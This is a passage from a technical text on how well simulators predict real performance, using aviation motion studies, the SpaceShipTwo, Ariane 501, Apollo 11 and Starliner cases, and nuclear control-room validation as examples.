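|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

The last column shows when to stop simulator practice. If a simulator hour costs a fifth as much as an aircraft hour, practice pays for itself as long as each hour saves at least 0.2 aircraft hours. The second block of four hours meets that threshold, but the third doesn't. A school that looked only at the overall ratio would continue after twelve hours, because that ratio is still 0.33.

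The ratio can also be negative, if simulator practice teaches a habit that trainees have to unlearn. A more basic limitation for safety work is that someone has to fly the task in the real aircraft to measure the ratio. It can therefore be used to measure how much a simulator helps with landings, but not with engine fires, because no one would deliberately start one.

### Does the simulator have to move?

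The longest-running argument about behavioural validity is over whether pilots need a moving platform. The standard platform stands on six extending legs. It can briefly push or tilt the pilot, but the legs soon reach their limit, so it can't reproduce the sustained forces of a long turn. *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, by Zaal, Schroeder and Chung, reports that about 80% of the roughly 800 training devices the FAA qualifies can move in all six degrees of freedom.

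In theory, simulator motion is most useful for disturbances, such as a gust or an engine failure. The inner ear may detect a sudden swing before the eyes do, and it works wherever the pilot is looking. When pilots start a manoeuvre themselves, they already know the aircraft is about to move, and they can generally correct the manoeuvre using the instruments or the view outside.

Ideally, researchers would train some pilots with motion and some without, then test them all in the aircraft. Nobody has done this with a commercial airliner. Most studies use quasi-transfer instead, in which a simulator with the motion switched on stands in for the aircraft in the final test. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, ran four such studies for the FAA. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training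 and Evaluation*, reviewed them in 2011:

- In the first, regional-airline captains practised engine failures on take-off in a turboprop simulator. Motion made almost no difference that would matter in service, but the platform reproduced sideways acceleration poorly, as many do.
- For the second, NASA engineers helped to improve the motion of a Boeing 747-400 simulator. While the groups trained, pilots with motion pressed the pedal 0.3 seconds sooner after an engine failure. The gap vanished once everyone had motion, and the pilots trained without it then flew the landing approaches more accurately.
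- The third tested pilots who were new to the Boeing 717. Those trained with motion reacted about half a second sooner in training, though this was only a statistical trend, and it vanished in the final test too. However, they kept a small advantage in holding their airspeed.
- In the fourth, inexperienced pilots trained either in a full simulator or in a fixed one with a moving seat and vibration from loudspeakers. Their pedal reactions did not differ.

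Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individual pilots. Vaden and Hall pooled seven studies in 2005 and found a d of 0.16 in favour of motion, which was not statistically significant. With a d of 0.16, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of those trained without it. De Winter, Dodou and Mulder pooled 24 studies, and the results behind their average differ widely. The figures below come from Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, who quoted them before the analysis appeared in a journal in 2012.

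| Studies pooled by De Winter, Dodou and Mulder | Effect of motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Manoeuvres the pilot starts | 0.07 |
| Disturbances from outside | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion | 1.19 |

Training with motion has a large effect on how pilots handle disturbances. The average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 80% of those trained without it. But the benefit nearly disappears when the final test is in an aircraft. The real aircraft may add so much variation that it hides the benefit, or pilots who train on a moving platform may get good at flying that platform. It is hard to tell which, in part because the studies span four decades of equipment.

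The Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, objected in 2007 to using a simulator as a stand-in for the aircraft. It argued that pilots who train without motion adapt to its absence, so their success proves that they can adapt, not that they can fly the aircraft. The Volpe researchers replied that people use their sense of balance all their lives and don't need a simulator to teach them, and that pilots have to learn to trust their instruments over their bodies anyway. If early habits are as strong as the union said, the pilots trained with motion should have done better in a final test with motion. The Regional Airline Association estimated in 2008 that motion platforms add 25% to the cost of renting a simulator, and argued that cheaper devices would give more pilots access to practice.

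The Volpe researchers were reviewing their own work, and none of their four studies included a stall or an upset. Zaal and colleagues included both. They trained 61 general aviation pilots with no motion, with one of two amounts of ordinary platform motion, or with the full motion of NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which moves about ten times as far as a training simulator. All the pilots then took the final test with full motion. The type of motion in training affected how often pilots triggered a second stall warning while recovering from a stall, how hard they pulled out of an upset, how quickly they used the pedals after an engine failure, and where they touched down. Some of these effects were only marginally significant and some were in the wrong direction, so the researchers warned trainers against oversimplifying.

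The union's argument is weak for experienced airline pilots practising engine failures and landings, where several studies found almost no benefit. It is stronger for helicopters and still unsettled for stalls and upsets. *Training Value of a Fixed-Base Flight Simulator with a Dynamic Seat*, by Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Go, argues for a compromise on the grounds that pilots feel motion through several senses, so a simulator may need to stimulate only some of them.

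A simulator can be good enough for training but still give a wrong measure of how people would behave in service. In the 747 study, pilots who trained without motion learned no less, but their reactions were 0.3 seconds slower while the motion was off. An engineer who used those reaction times to set a limit for the real aircraft would have got the limit wrong.

### When people know what is coming

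Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to fail, and often know what. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) that tested how much this matters. Airline pilots faced abnormal events in a high-fidelity simulator, first in the familiar form used in training and then unexpectedly, as they might happen on an ordinary flight. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar form, but when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

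Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is the reflex that follows a sudden bang or jolt, and it mostly passes within seconds. Surprise is the discovery that events don't fit what one believed was happening. It can occur without a bang or jolt, and it can last until the person has worked out a new explanation. A simulator can easily produce a bang or jolt, but surprising participants is harder because they know they are being tested.

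A later experiment compared pilots trained on predictable scenarios with pilots trained on varied, unpredictable ones. The two groups performed about equally in the control tests, but the pilots with varied training coped better with an unexpected situation, a difference that an ordinary check would have missed. The FAA has since funded a review of the research, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022).

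People respond faster to a failure they expect. To deal with a failure, an operator has to notice it, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Someone told to expect an engine failure has already worked out what it is and chosen a response, so the simulator measures little more than how quickly they can see a light and push a pedal. That is close to the shortest time anyone could achieve in service.

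Adding a fixed margin doesn't solve this, because surprise increases the spread of response times as well as the average. Suppose ten crews who expect a failure all respond in 3 to 5 seconds, and a cautious engineer doubles the longest time to set a limit of 10 seconds. If the failure comes unannounced, eight of the crews might respond in 5 to 8 seconds while the other two spend 25 seconds pursuing a wrong explanation. The average rises to roughly 10 seconds, which makes the limit look tight, but a fifth of the crews have missed it by 15 seconds. These figures are invented, but Casner and his colleagues found that responses spread out in the same way.

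A simulator can also make people look worse than they are. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe a "simulator mind set", in which pilots are too relaxed or do things they would never do in the aircraft. There is no standard correction for converting times measured in a simulator into times in service.

### SpaceShipTwo and the missing forces

On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, a rocket-powered spaceplane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured. The spaceplane had a system called the feather, which swung its twin tail booms upwards for re-entry. Locks held the booms down until then. The copilot was supposed to open the locks at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), but he opened them at about Mach 0.82, when the air was pushing the tail up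 harder than the remaining mechanism could hold it down.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), he took part in 112 simulator runs in the eleven weeks before the flight, 65 of them in the last month. The investigators found no record of him opening the locks early. He opened them late once, four days before the accident, and the team discussed it with him afterwards.

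Scaled had told the FAA that the simulator had "great fidelity", and it did copy the cockpit's layout and model the vehicle's flight in detail. The NTSB found that it did not reproduce several other things:

- The simulator did not move, so pilots felt neither the rocket's vibration nor its acceleration. As the copilot reached for the handle, the force pressing him down into his seat rose from 1 to 2.3 times his weight, and the rocket was pushing him forward at about 2.5 times his weight.
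- The handle was lighter than the real one, though nobody had measured by how much.
- Pilots practised without the helmets, oxygen masks, gloves and parachutes that they wore in flight.
- Opening the locks early had no effect in the simulator, so a pilot who did so would not have learned that it was fatal.

Scaled did give its pilots practice at high acceleration in an aerobatic aeroplane, but they practised the task in a different machine. The copilot had not flown SpaceShipTwo under rocket power for 18 months. The cockpit video shows that his hand first went to the wrong place on the handle.

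The board treated these gaps as secondary. It said the probable cause was Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. That failure "set the stage" for the copilot's mistake, which the board attributed to time pressure and to vibration and loads he had not recently experienced. AVweb's *NTSB Blames “Single-Point Error” In Spaceship Two Crash* reports that the board members debated whether the copilot's action belonged in the probable cause, and revised the text after a half-hour break.

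The copilot was under time pressure. The crew had to abandon the flight if the locks were still closed at Mach 1.8, and a warning came on at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after the correct moment to unlock them. But the simulator could reproduce that timing, and he had coped with it there, so the vibration and loads are the clearest difference between the successful simulator runs and the flight. The board counted them among the causes of his mistake because his lack of recent experience with them could have added to his stress and workload. That inference is reasonable, but nobody can test it by rerunning the flight without the vibration and loads.

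A better simulator would not have solved the problem. An ordinary moving platform could have shaken the copilot but could not have kept him under a load of more than twice his weight. The 112 runs were also too few to show that the error was rare enough. Even if every run had included the locks and had been independent and representative of the flight, 112 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 1 in 38. Scaled's target for the feather moving by itself during the boost was one in a million, and it met that target in its analysis by assuming that the pilot would always open the locks at the right time.

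The board's main criticism was that Scaled had relied on training alone, when a mechanical lock or a requirement for both pilots to confirm the speed could have caught the mistake. Virgin Galactic later fitted a device to block the handle during critical phases of flight. It also added vibration to its simulator, but the simulator still could not reproduce the loads.

### Checking behaviour in practice

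The most direct check is to compare how people behave in the simulator with records from service. Engineers choose an event captured by flight recorders or plant logs, run it in the simulator with crews who don't know which event it is, and compare response times and errors. As with a qualification test, they should write down the acceptable difference beforehand. They should start with routine tasks, because there are thousands of records of normal approaches or pump changeovers and very few of emergencies. The emergencies on record are also a biased sample, since investigators study the ones that went badly. And a log shows when an operator closed a valve, but not when the operator first noticed the problem.

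Trials in a simulator and in an aircraft are hard to match. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe a study at Delft University of Technology that compared pilots in a Cessna Citation jet with pilots in its simulator, with the outside view covered in both. Control movements differed only slightly between the two, which is encouraging. But only one of the pilots from the aircraft also flew the simulator, so differences between individuals could have hidden a difference between the machines or been mistaken for one.

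Experienced participants behave more like the people who will do the job, and they notice what the simulator lacks. The Halden research project in Norway had two former control-room operators, tested one at a time, look after three small simulated reactors. They managed, though the multitasking seemed to increase their workload. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* (Blackett, 2023) describes how the researchers then assessed the simulator itself. Psychologists and people with long experience of running plants rated each part green, yellow or red for use in further studies. They rated the room layout green and the alarms red. The simulator had only 16 alarm tiles and no sound, and even with the team's hand-operated additions it couldn't present several alarms from several reactors at once. The operators' success is therefore weak evidence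 that one person could cope with such alarms, which is when someone looking after three reactors would be most likely to fail.

Using experienced operators also has a drawback, because they bring habits from their old plant that newcomers to a new design won't have. A test that uses only veterans will miss the errors made by people who have never worked in another control room.

Unannounced events are the best way to counter participants' expectation that something will go wrong. Testers can present the session as an exercise in something else, let an hour of ordinary work pass before the failure, and include sessions in which nothing fails. They need to keep crews who have finished from talking to those still waiting. Afterwards, they should ask each participant what they had been expecting and include the answers in the results. A given failure can surprise a crew only once, so twenty crews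 provide twenty measurements, and repeating the test with the same crews the next day no longer measures how they respond to surprise.

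## Using simulators to find design faults before release

People who expect a failure give misleading response times, but they are still good at finding faults in a design. An operator waiting for something to break can see as well as anyone that a warning is too small to read. Engineers can therefore start looking for faults long before they have anything realistic to operate, and add more of the real equipment as the design matures.

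### From a paper mock-up to a whole mission

The stages have different names in different industries, and small projects skip some of them, but the full sequence runs roughly as follows.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or static mock-up | Only the layout | Missing information, small text, misleading names, controls out of reach | Anything that depends on timing or on how the machine responds |
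| Part-task prototype | The look and behaviour of one system's controls | Awkward navigation, missing feedback, steps in the wrong order | Faults in the supplier's own software, conflicts with the crew's other work |
| Engineering simulator | Often the controls, sometimes nothing | Poor handling, tasks that compete for attention | Timing and wiring faults between real computers |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Flight computers, sometimes sensors and cables | Late or garbled data, equipment from two suppliers that doesn't work together | Errors that pass from one phase of a mission to the next, if each run covers only one phase |
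| End-to-end mission run | As much as the rig can hold | Wrong clocks, leftover settings, bad hand-overs between phases | Physical effects that nobody put in the model |

Boring's *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* ties the tests of a new control-room display to how much of the design is finished. At 30%, operators and specialists comment on still pictures of the screens. At 70%, they use a working prototype and testers can measure how well they do. At 100%, the utility holds a dry run before the formal acceptance test, unless the earlier results were good enough.

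The NRC's review guide mentions tests during design but does not require them, so the main reason to run them is that faults take less time and money to fix early. Renaming a button on a drawing takes minutes. Once the button is in a control room, the same change can require new software, revised procedures, retrained crews and a wait for the next planned shutdown, which may be 18 months away. In spaceflight, a fault discovered late can destroy the vehicle.

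### The turbine control studies

A nuclear plant's turbine control system opens and closes the valves that let steam into the turbine. Regulators do not class it as a safety system, but a mistake with it can stop the turbine and then the reactor. *Development of a Fleet-Level Human Factors Engineering Program* (2019) describes how Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with the utility Duke Energy on digital replacements for the old controls at the Brunswick, Robinson and Harris plants.

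The laboratory's simulator is a set of large touchscreens that show a plant's control boards and run the same model as the plant's own training simulator. Designers can replace a row of dials with a new display by changing the picture. On the training simulator they would have to cut into the panels, which makes no sense while the design is still changing.

Ulrich, Boring and Lew (2014) describe two workshops in *Human Factors Engineering Design Phase Report for Control Room Modernization*. At the first, in February 2014, three licensed operators and an instructor worked through four scenarios, including a leaking steam-generator tube and the connection of the generator to the grid. Mortenson and Boring report in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* that operators at the Robinson workshop spent the first day running the simulated plant live with the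 existing controls, which gave observers a baseline. On the second day, they repeated the scenarios with still pictures of the new screens, saying aloud what they would check and press. They could switch between pictures but not use them to control anything, because nobody had yet modelled the new turbine system.

Three human-factors specialists also went through the NRC's 2,195 guidelines for control-room displays and picked out 78 that made sense for such an early design. Together, the operators and specialists found nearly 100 issues on 30 screens. Most were easy to settle, and the examples show how much a still picture can reveal:

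- Operators would have had to hunt through several screens for values they needed while running the turbine. The reviewers wanted these values on permanent display.
- The screens showed valve positions in red and green, but red also meant an urgent alarm. The reviewers recommended shades of grey, against the utility's own style guide.
- Some screens had "turbine startup" in their titles but did other jobs.
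- One of the two places for the new controls had no room for a keyboard, so the reviewers asked for a way to enter every value with a trackpad.

The team listed each issue under the screen it concerned, as programmers do with bugs, and recorded whether it had an agreed fix, a suggestion or an unanswered question. This mattered because two suppliers were building different halves of the system, and a question about one half could easily have been lost among the issues for the other.

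In July 2014 the laboratory held a three-day workshop with a working prototype. An instructor and two former shift operators, each with more than 20 years in the industry, used the old controls to start the turbine and deal with a loss of coolant. On the second day each of them explored the new screens alone, and then they repeated the start-up together, cut power rapidly and tested the valves. One of the faults they found was a label, "All steam valves open", on a test that opened only some of the valves, because the others had to stay shut to keep the turbine from speeding up. An operator who took the label literally would have misunderstood the turbine's state, and the operators and the design team had to discuss the label to clear up the confusion.

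This workshop produced fewer than a third as many issues as the first. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the drop to repairs, which surely explain most of it, but much the same team was reviewing much the same screens, and a new crew might have noticed more. The team also collected video, questionnaires and simulator logs, but the observers' notes and the discussions after each scenario were the most useful for improving the design. The video and logs needed weeks of analysis, which the plant's shutdown schedule did not allow.

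In August 2017, Idaho National Laboratory compared old and digital turbine controls for a larger plant, timing a crew of three who had worked together on shift. Starting the turbine took 42 minutes 49 seconds with the old controls and 38 minutes 24 seconds with the digital ones. With an extra screen showing an overview of the turbine, it took 34 minutes 44 seconds. The crew always used the three versions in this order, so some of the 19% reduction may come from practice. The researchers doubted this, because the crew had rehearsed start-ups thoroughly at their own plant. But the crew had not rehearsed with the new screens, so using them in the second run may have helped in the third.

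The crew also cut the plant's output by 30%. With the digital controls, the electrical output typically deviated from a smooth decline by about 17 megawatts, compared with 33 with the old ones, although two of the coolant temperatures varied slightly more. The operators still preferred the old controls. The researchers suspected familiarity was the reason, which is plausible after only a few hours with the digital ones, but three people's preferences aren't enough to confirm it.

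These prototypes were quick to build because the new screens ran on the simulator's existing turbine model, and programmers wrote new control logic only where the digital system would do something different. One supplier was sceptical of a prototype built by outsiders, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the supplier came to appreciate having design problems corrected before they caused expensive rework. This kind of prototype tests the screens well but the control system poorly, because it doesn't include the supplier's real control software.

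*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes the acceptance test of one of these turbine systems, after its design had been through expert reviews and operator studies. The test revealed nothing serious enough to stop the project. But the button for closing all the valves, which operators need to stop the turbine, was greyed out and did nothing. It was also too easy to send a command by accidentally double-clicking the trackpad. A still picture can't reveal either fault, but an earlier prototype might have revealed the dead button if it contained enough of the real logic.

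### Real computers in a simulated Shuttle

Engineers need the actual computers to test the supplier's actual software. NASA had them in the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory in Houston, which held a complete set of the Space Shuttle's electronics. Technicians laid out the equipment as it was in the vehicle and connected it with cables of the same length. NASA gave the laboratory an orbiter number, OV-095.

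The laboratory used this equipment for hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which other computers simulated the flight for the five real flight computers. Astronauts could fly the simulation from a cockpit. The tests continued from mission to mission until the Shuttle retired in 2011.

The real computers mattered because the Shuttle depended on close agreement between them. Four ran the same program and compared their outputs many times a second, and the fifth ran backup software from a different contractor. A message that arrived a few thousandths of a second late on the real equipment could make a healthy computer look faulty, even though all five programs could agree perfectly when run on a single desktop machine.

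Even this laboratory did not prevent a timing fault from disrupting the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981. About twenty minutes before lift-off, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the launch by two days. The fault had roughly a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time someone started up the computers. A laboratory would have had a 37% chance of not seeing it in 67 fresh starts, and would have needed about 200 starts for a 95% chance of seeing it. But simulator sessions often resume from a saved state to save time, and a session that resumes after start-up can't reveal a fault in the start-up, however long it runs.

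### The alarm rehearsal before Apollo 11

Simulators can also reveal faults in the rules that people follow. In early July 1969, about two weeks before the first Moon landing, flight controllers in Houston rehearsed the descent with astronauts in a simulator. The training team triggered computer alarm 1201, which meant that the landing computer was overloaded and had restarted, dropping its less urgent jobs. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, had no rule for this alarm. He called for an abort, and the flight director, Gene Kranz, ordered one.

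At the debriefing, training supervisor Richard Koos told them the abort had been a mistake. The computer had still been steering the spacecraft correctly, and nothing else was wrong. Kranz told Bales to work out what each alarm meant. Bales and his colleagues, including a young computer specialist named Jack Garman, wrote down which alarms required an abort. Garman kept a handwritten list at his desk.

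On 20 July, during the real descent, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin reported alarm 1202, which was closely related to the one in the rehearsal. Garman recognised it, and within about half a minute Bales told Kranz to continue. The alarm returned several times and alarm 1201 also appeared, but the controllers gave the same answer each time.

The rehearsal and the real landing make an unusually close comparison, although no one can rerun the landing without the rehearsal. The same controller faced the same kind of alarm in both, within about two weeks. In the rehearsal he had no rule for the alarm and aborted a landing that could have continued. He had a rule by the time of the real landing, and he let it continue.

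The rehearsal exposed the missing rule but not the cause of the alarms, which was an electrical mismatch between the computer and the rendezvous radar. The radar's electronics sent the computer so many false signals that handling them took more than a tenth of its time. The trainers did not know about the mismatch and had put in the alarm by hand to see what the controllers would do. To find the mismatch, engineers would have needed to run a landing with the real radar electronics connected to the real computer and the switches set as they were in flight.

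### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew on 4 June 1996 and destroyed itself about 40 seconds later. Its guidance depended on two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), each system measured the rocket's attitude and movement and used an internal computer to calculate angles and velocities. The equipment came from Ariane 4, where it had an excellent record.

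The chain of events started with an alignment function that calibrated the unit on the pad before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown interrupted at the last moment could resume quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers kept the function because it worked on Ariane 4.

The software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 gained about five times faster than Ariane 4. It converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. The value became too large, and no code handled the error. According to BTW Media's summary of the findings, both units shut down about one data cycle apart, as their specification required. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault, in which case switching to the backup makes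 sense. But the backup was running the same software on the same trajectory and had already failed.

The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main flight computer used as if it described the rocket's attitude. ESA (1996) reports that the nozzles of both boosters then swung to their limits, followed by the main engine's nozzle, and that the rocket veered abruptly and broke up enough to trigger its self-destruct system.

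Engineers recovered the unit that failed last, which was valuable because, according to ESA, the telemetry carried failure data only from whichever unit failed first. Investigators then reproduced the failure by running the inertial software with the lost flight's trajectory.

The programme could have done that run before the launch. A technician could have mounted one real unit on a turntable, fed it electrical signals representing Ariane 5's planned acceleration, and waited 40 seconds. The test did not need the rest of the rocket, although a closed-loop run, with the real unit's output steering a simulated rocket, would have shown the consequences too. The programme did run closed-loop tests of the whole flight control system, but it used a computer model of the inertial units instead of the real ones. The model produced correct angles and velocities and did not contain the alignment function's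 error.

The engineers made the substitution because they considered the units already qualified, doubted that their test signals were precise enough for real units, and needed a model to simulate the units' failures. Precise signals matter for measuring how accurately a rocket navigates, but rough ones are enough to check whether a unit keeps working. Simulating failures is a reason to use a model as well as the real units. The units' earlier qualification was the most misleading reason. They had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, as Furniss reported in Flight International at the time, but nobody had tested them for Ariane 5's new trajectory.

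Furniss also reported that the inquiry's new measures would cost up to $320 million and that the next flight was delayed well into 1997. Furniss counted among the losses the rocket's four Cluster science satellites, worth more than $500 million.

### Starliner's clock and thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight without a crew in December 2019, on an Atlas V rocket. The capsule should have set its clock from the rocket's mission clock during the last part of the countdown. It read the rocket's clock too early, when that clock still showed a different time, so the capsule's own clock was about 11 hours wrong.

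The rocket flew normally and released the capsule about 15 minutes after launch. Starliner had to fire its own engines about 16 minutes later to stay in orbit. It missed that burn because, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), the clock error upset the guidance software's calculation. The capsule also began firing its small thrusters as though it were in a later part of the flight. Controllers tried to intervene but had trouble with the radio link. By the time they got the capsule into a safe orbit, it had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station.

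Engineers found a second fault only because the first had prompted them to recheck other parts of the software while the capsule was still in orbit. Before re-entry, the capsule separates from its service module, which then fires its thrusters to move away. The software had the wrong list of thrusters for this manoeuvre, so the module might have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

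Boeing had tested the flight in segments. The joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated, and the orbital tests started with a correct clock, so each segment could pass despite the clock error. To expose the error, a test would have had to start before the capsule read the rocket's clock and continue past the orbital burn, about a quarter of an hour after separation.

For the disposal manoeuvre, Boeing had replaced the service module's propulsion controller with an emulator, a program that imitates a piece of hardware, because the real controller was in use for an engine test. The emulator did not expose the wrong thruster list, but a run with the real controller from separation to the end of the manoeuvre would have.

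NASA published the review team's actions in 2020. Boeing had to correct both pieces of code, improve its reviews and recheck its software whenever the hardware design changed. It also had to run better end-to-end tests, with simulations or emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, written after Ariane 501, is stricter. It recommends using as much real equipment as is technically feasible, realistic inputs and complete closed-loop tests before any mission. NASA's wording is more practical, but engineers can't tell whether an emulator is similar enough until they have compared it with the real item.

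Starliner's later problems show the limits of simulated flights. On the second uncrewed flight, in 2022, the capsule reached the station, but three of its service module's thrusters failed on the way, according to Aerospace America. More thrusters failed when Starliner carried two astronauts in June 2024. NASA brought the capsule back without them, and they returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. NASA completed its investigation in November 2025 and says it found a combination of hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns.

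The investigators' first root cause was that NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to learn what it needed to know to certify the spacecraft. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* also quotes the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that earlier investigations had stopped short of the direct cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". If engineers have not explained why a thruster failed on the last flight, a simulation of the next flight will show it working. A complete simulated mission would have caught the clock error in 2019, but to find the thruster problem Boeing needed to fire real thrusters on the ground, with the heating and pattern of use they would meet in flight.

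### Is a full run too expensive?

Boeing's managers explained in 2020 that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that dividing it into segments had seemed more logical. This defence has some merit, because a long run occupies scarce equipment and staff, and engineers may have to start again if it fails in the twentieth hour. Segments also let them test many more variations. If a mission has ten phases and five possible faults in each, 50 short runs cover every fault once. Covering every combination of one fault per phase would take nearly ten million full runs, not counting those in which some phases go normally.

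But one ordinary run, rather than all the combinations, would have been enough to find Starliner's clock error, which appeared on a flight where everything else went to plan. Boeing set aside $410 million after that 2019 flight, mainly to pay for a second one. A simulator run would probably have cost less than $1 million. Even at that price, it would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 410 chance of catching a fault that would otherwise spoil the mission, and Starliner had two such faults.

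The hundredth full run is less worthwhile than the first, since each successful run makes it less likely that another ordinary one will find anything. It therefore makes sense to run the planned mission in full, repeat that run when the software or hardware changes significantly, and test variations in segments. Engineers should start each segment from the state in which the previous one ended. If they enter a fresh clock reading and clean settings instead, they remove the errors that would have carried over from one segment to the next. At least some full runs should begin with the power off, to catch start-up faults like the Shuttle's.

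Hardware availability is a harder problem than running time. A programme may have only one propulsion controller, and two teams may need it. They can reasonably use an emulator for most of the work to keep the tests moving, but it is a mistake to treat the emulator's result as final without repeating the test once the controller is available again.

### Which interfaces need the real equipment

Engineers can't connect every real item in a test, so they need a rule for when a stand-in is unacceptable. These cases suggest that if two items exchange data and a wrong or missing value could cause a loss before anyone had time to correct it, engineers must run the real items together at least once, in the versions that will fly, for the whole period of that exchange.

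This rule would have required testing Ariane 5's inertial units with its main flight computer, because the rocket broke up within seconds of receiving bad data. It would also have required testing Starliner's propulsion controller with the software for the disposal manoeuvre, since the service module could have hit the capsule before controllers understood what was happening. The clock is a slightly less obvious case because controllers had some time to correct it, but they could do so only if the radio link worked, and a safety argument shouldn't depend on that. The rule would also have put the Apollo radar electronics on the same test bench as the landing computer.

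A prototype running on an old control model was a reasonable stand-in during the design of the turbine screens in Idaho, because the crew can usually check a wrong number on a screen against another instrument. The connection between the stop button and the turbine valves should be tested with the real software, because an operator who presses that button may not have time to look for another way to stop the turbine.

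A stand-in can share a mistake with the system under test, just as a reactor simulator can share one with the model used to check it. The risk is greatest when programmers built both from the same incomplete document, such as Ariane's specification, which left out the new trajectory. An item that worked in the past still needs testing unless the new conditions match those in which it worked.

Sometimes the real items can't run together on the ground because the interface involves weightlessness, re-entry heating or the force of the air on a tail. Engineers can still test each side with the real hardware, check the stand-in against recordings from flight or from the closest physical test, and start with uncrewed flights. They should also add protection that works even if the model is wrong. For Ariane's inertial units, this could have been as simple as continuing to send the best available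 estimate instead of shutting down, a change the inquiry board recommended after the accident.

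## Running the acceptance test of operators and control room together

The nuclear industry ends the design of a control room with integrated system validation (ISV), a performance test of whether crews, displays, procedures and automation together run the plant safely. The test is needed because a control room can be hard to operate even when each part has passed its own checks. For example, the alarms may be clear and the procedures correct, but a crew that has to close a procedure to open the screen that the procedure refers to may lose its place during an accident.

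US regulations require a control room to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" but prescribe no particular test for this. NRC staff judge applications against the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which is guidance, not law. Much of its advice on validation goes back to *Integrated System Validation* (1997), in which O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues argued that testers have to observe the whole system because performance depends on how the components and the people work together. They rejected the older habit of calling a system valid once its components had proved reliable.

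The purpose of the test is to predict that crews who do well in the simulator will also do well in the plant. O'Hara and colleagues set four conditions for trusting that prediction:

- System representation: the simulator, crews and events resemble the plant's in every respect that affects the result.
- Performance representation: the measures cover what matters. A test that records only whether the reactor stayed cool would miss a crew that succeeded by luck.
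- Test design: the way testers run the sessions doesn't change the outcome, as it would if an instructor glanced at the right panel.
- Statistical conclusion: the results support what the testers claim about crews and events they didn't test.

### Choosing conditions and writing scenarios

The applicant begins by setting objectives specific enough for a test result to contradict. For example, "The smallest permitted crew can start emergency cooling within the time the safety analysis assumes" specifies a crew size, an action and a time limit, whereas "The crew can operate the plant" is too vague. The NRC wants the objectives to cover minimum, normal and maximum staffing, shift handovers, and whether crews notice and recover from their own errors. It also wants the test to check what the plant's risk analysis assumes about operators.

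Nobody can test every condition, so the applicant takes a sample. The plant conditions range from ordinary start-ups to severe accidents and include failures of the control room's screens and alarms. The tasks include every action identified as important in the risk analysis, the monitoring of automatic systems, and tasks that have caused problems at earlier plants. The sample must also include circumstances in which people tend to make mistakes, such as night work, poor lighting or a burst of alarms after a quiet hour. One scenario can combine several of these.

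Some scenarios should go beyond what the procedures cover. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator, where heat passes from the reactor's radioactive water to the clean water that becomes steam. Radiation monitors on the clean side normally reveal the leak. If these monitors have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level, which other faults could explain, and must work out the cause from its knowledge of the plant.

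Applicants know which scenarios suit their design and have a reason to choose them. The NRC therefore tells them not to fill the set with scenarios they expect to end well, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that follow a textbook accident. It also asks for some situations meant to provoke errors, because a control room should help people recover from mistakes as well as avoid them.

Each scenario then needs a script detailed enough for testers to repeat it exactly. The script sets the plant's starting state, the failures and what triggers them, the number of staff, the data to record and when to stop. Test staff play the people outside the control room, and the script specifies what they may say on the telephone. Otherwise, a tester playing a technician could tell one crew the diagnosis but not the next. If someone has to work in a radioactive area, the script adds the time needed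 to put on protective clothing.

### Simulator and crews

The simulator must first pass tests, like those for a training simulator, that check whether it matches the plant. For validation it should also include controls that no scenario needs, because an operator might reach for a neighbouring control by mistake. Background noise should be realistic, and readings should arrive with the same delay as in the plant.

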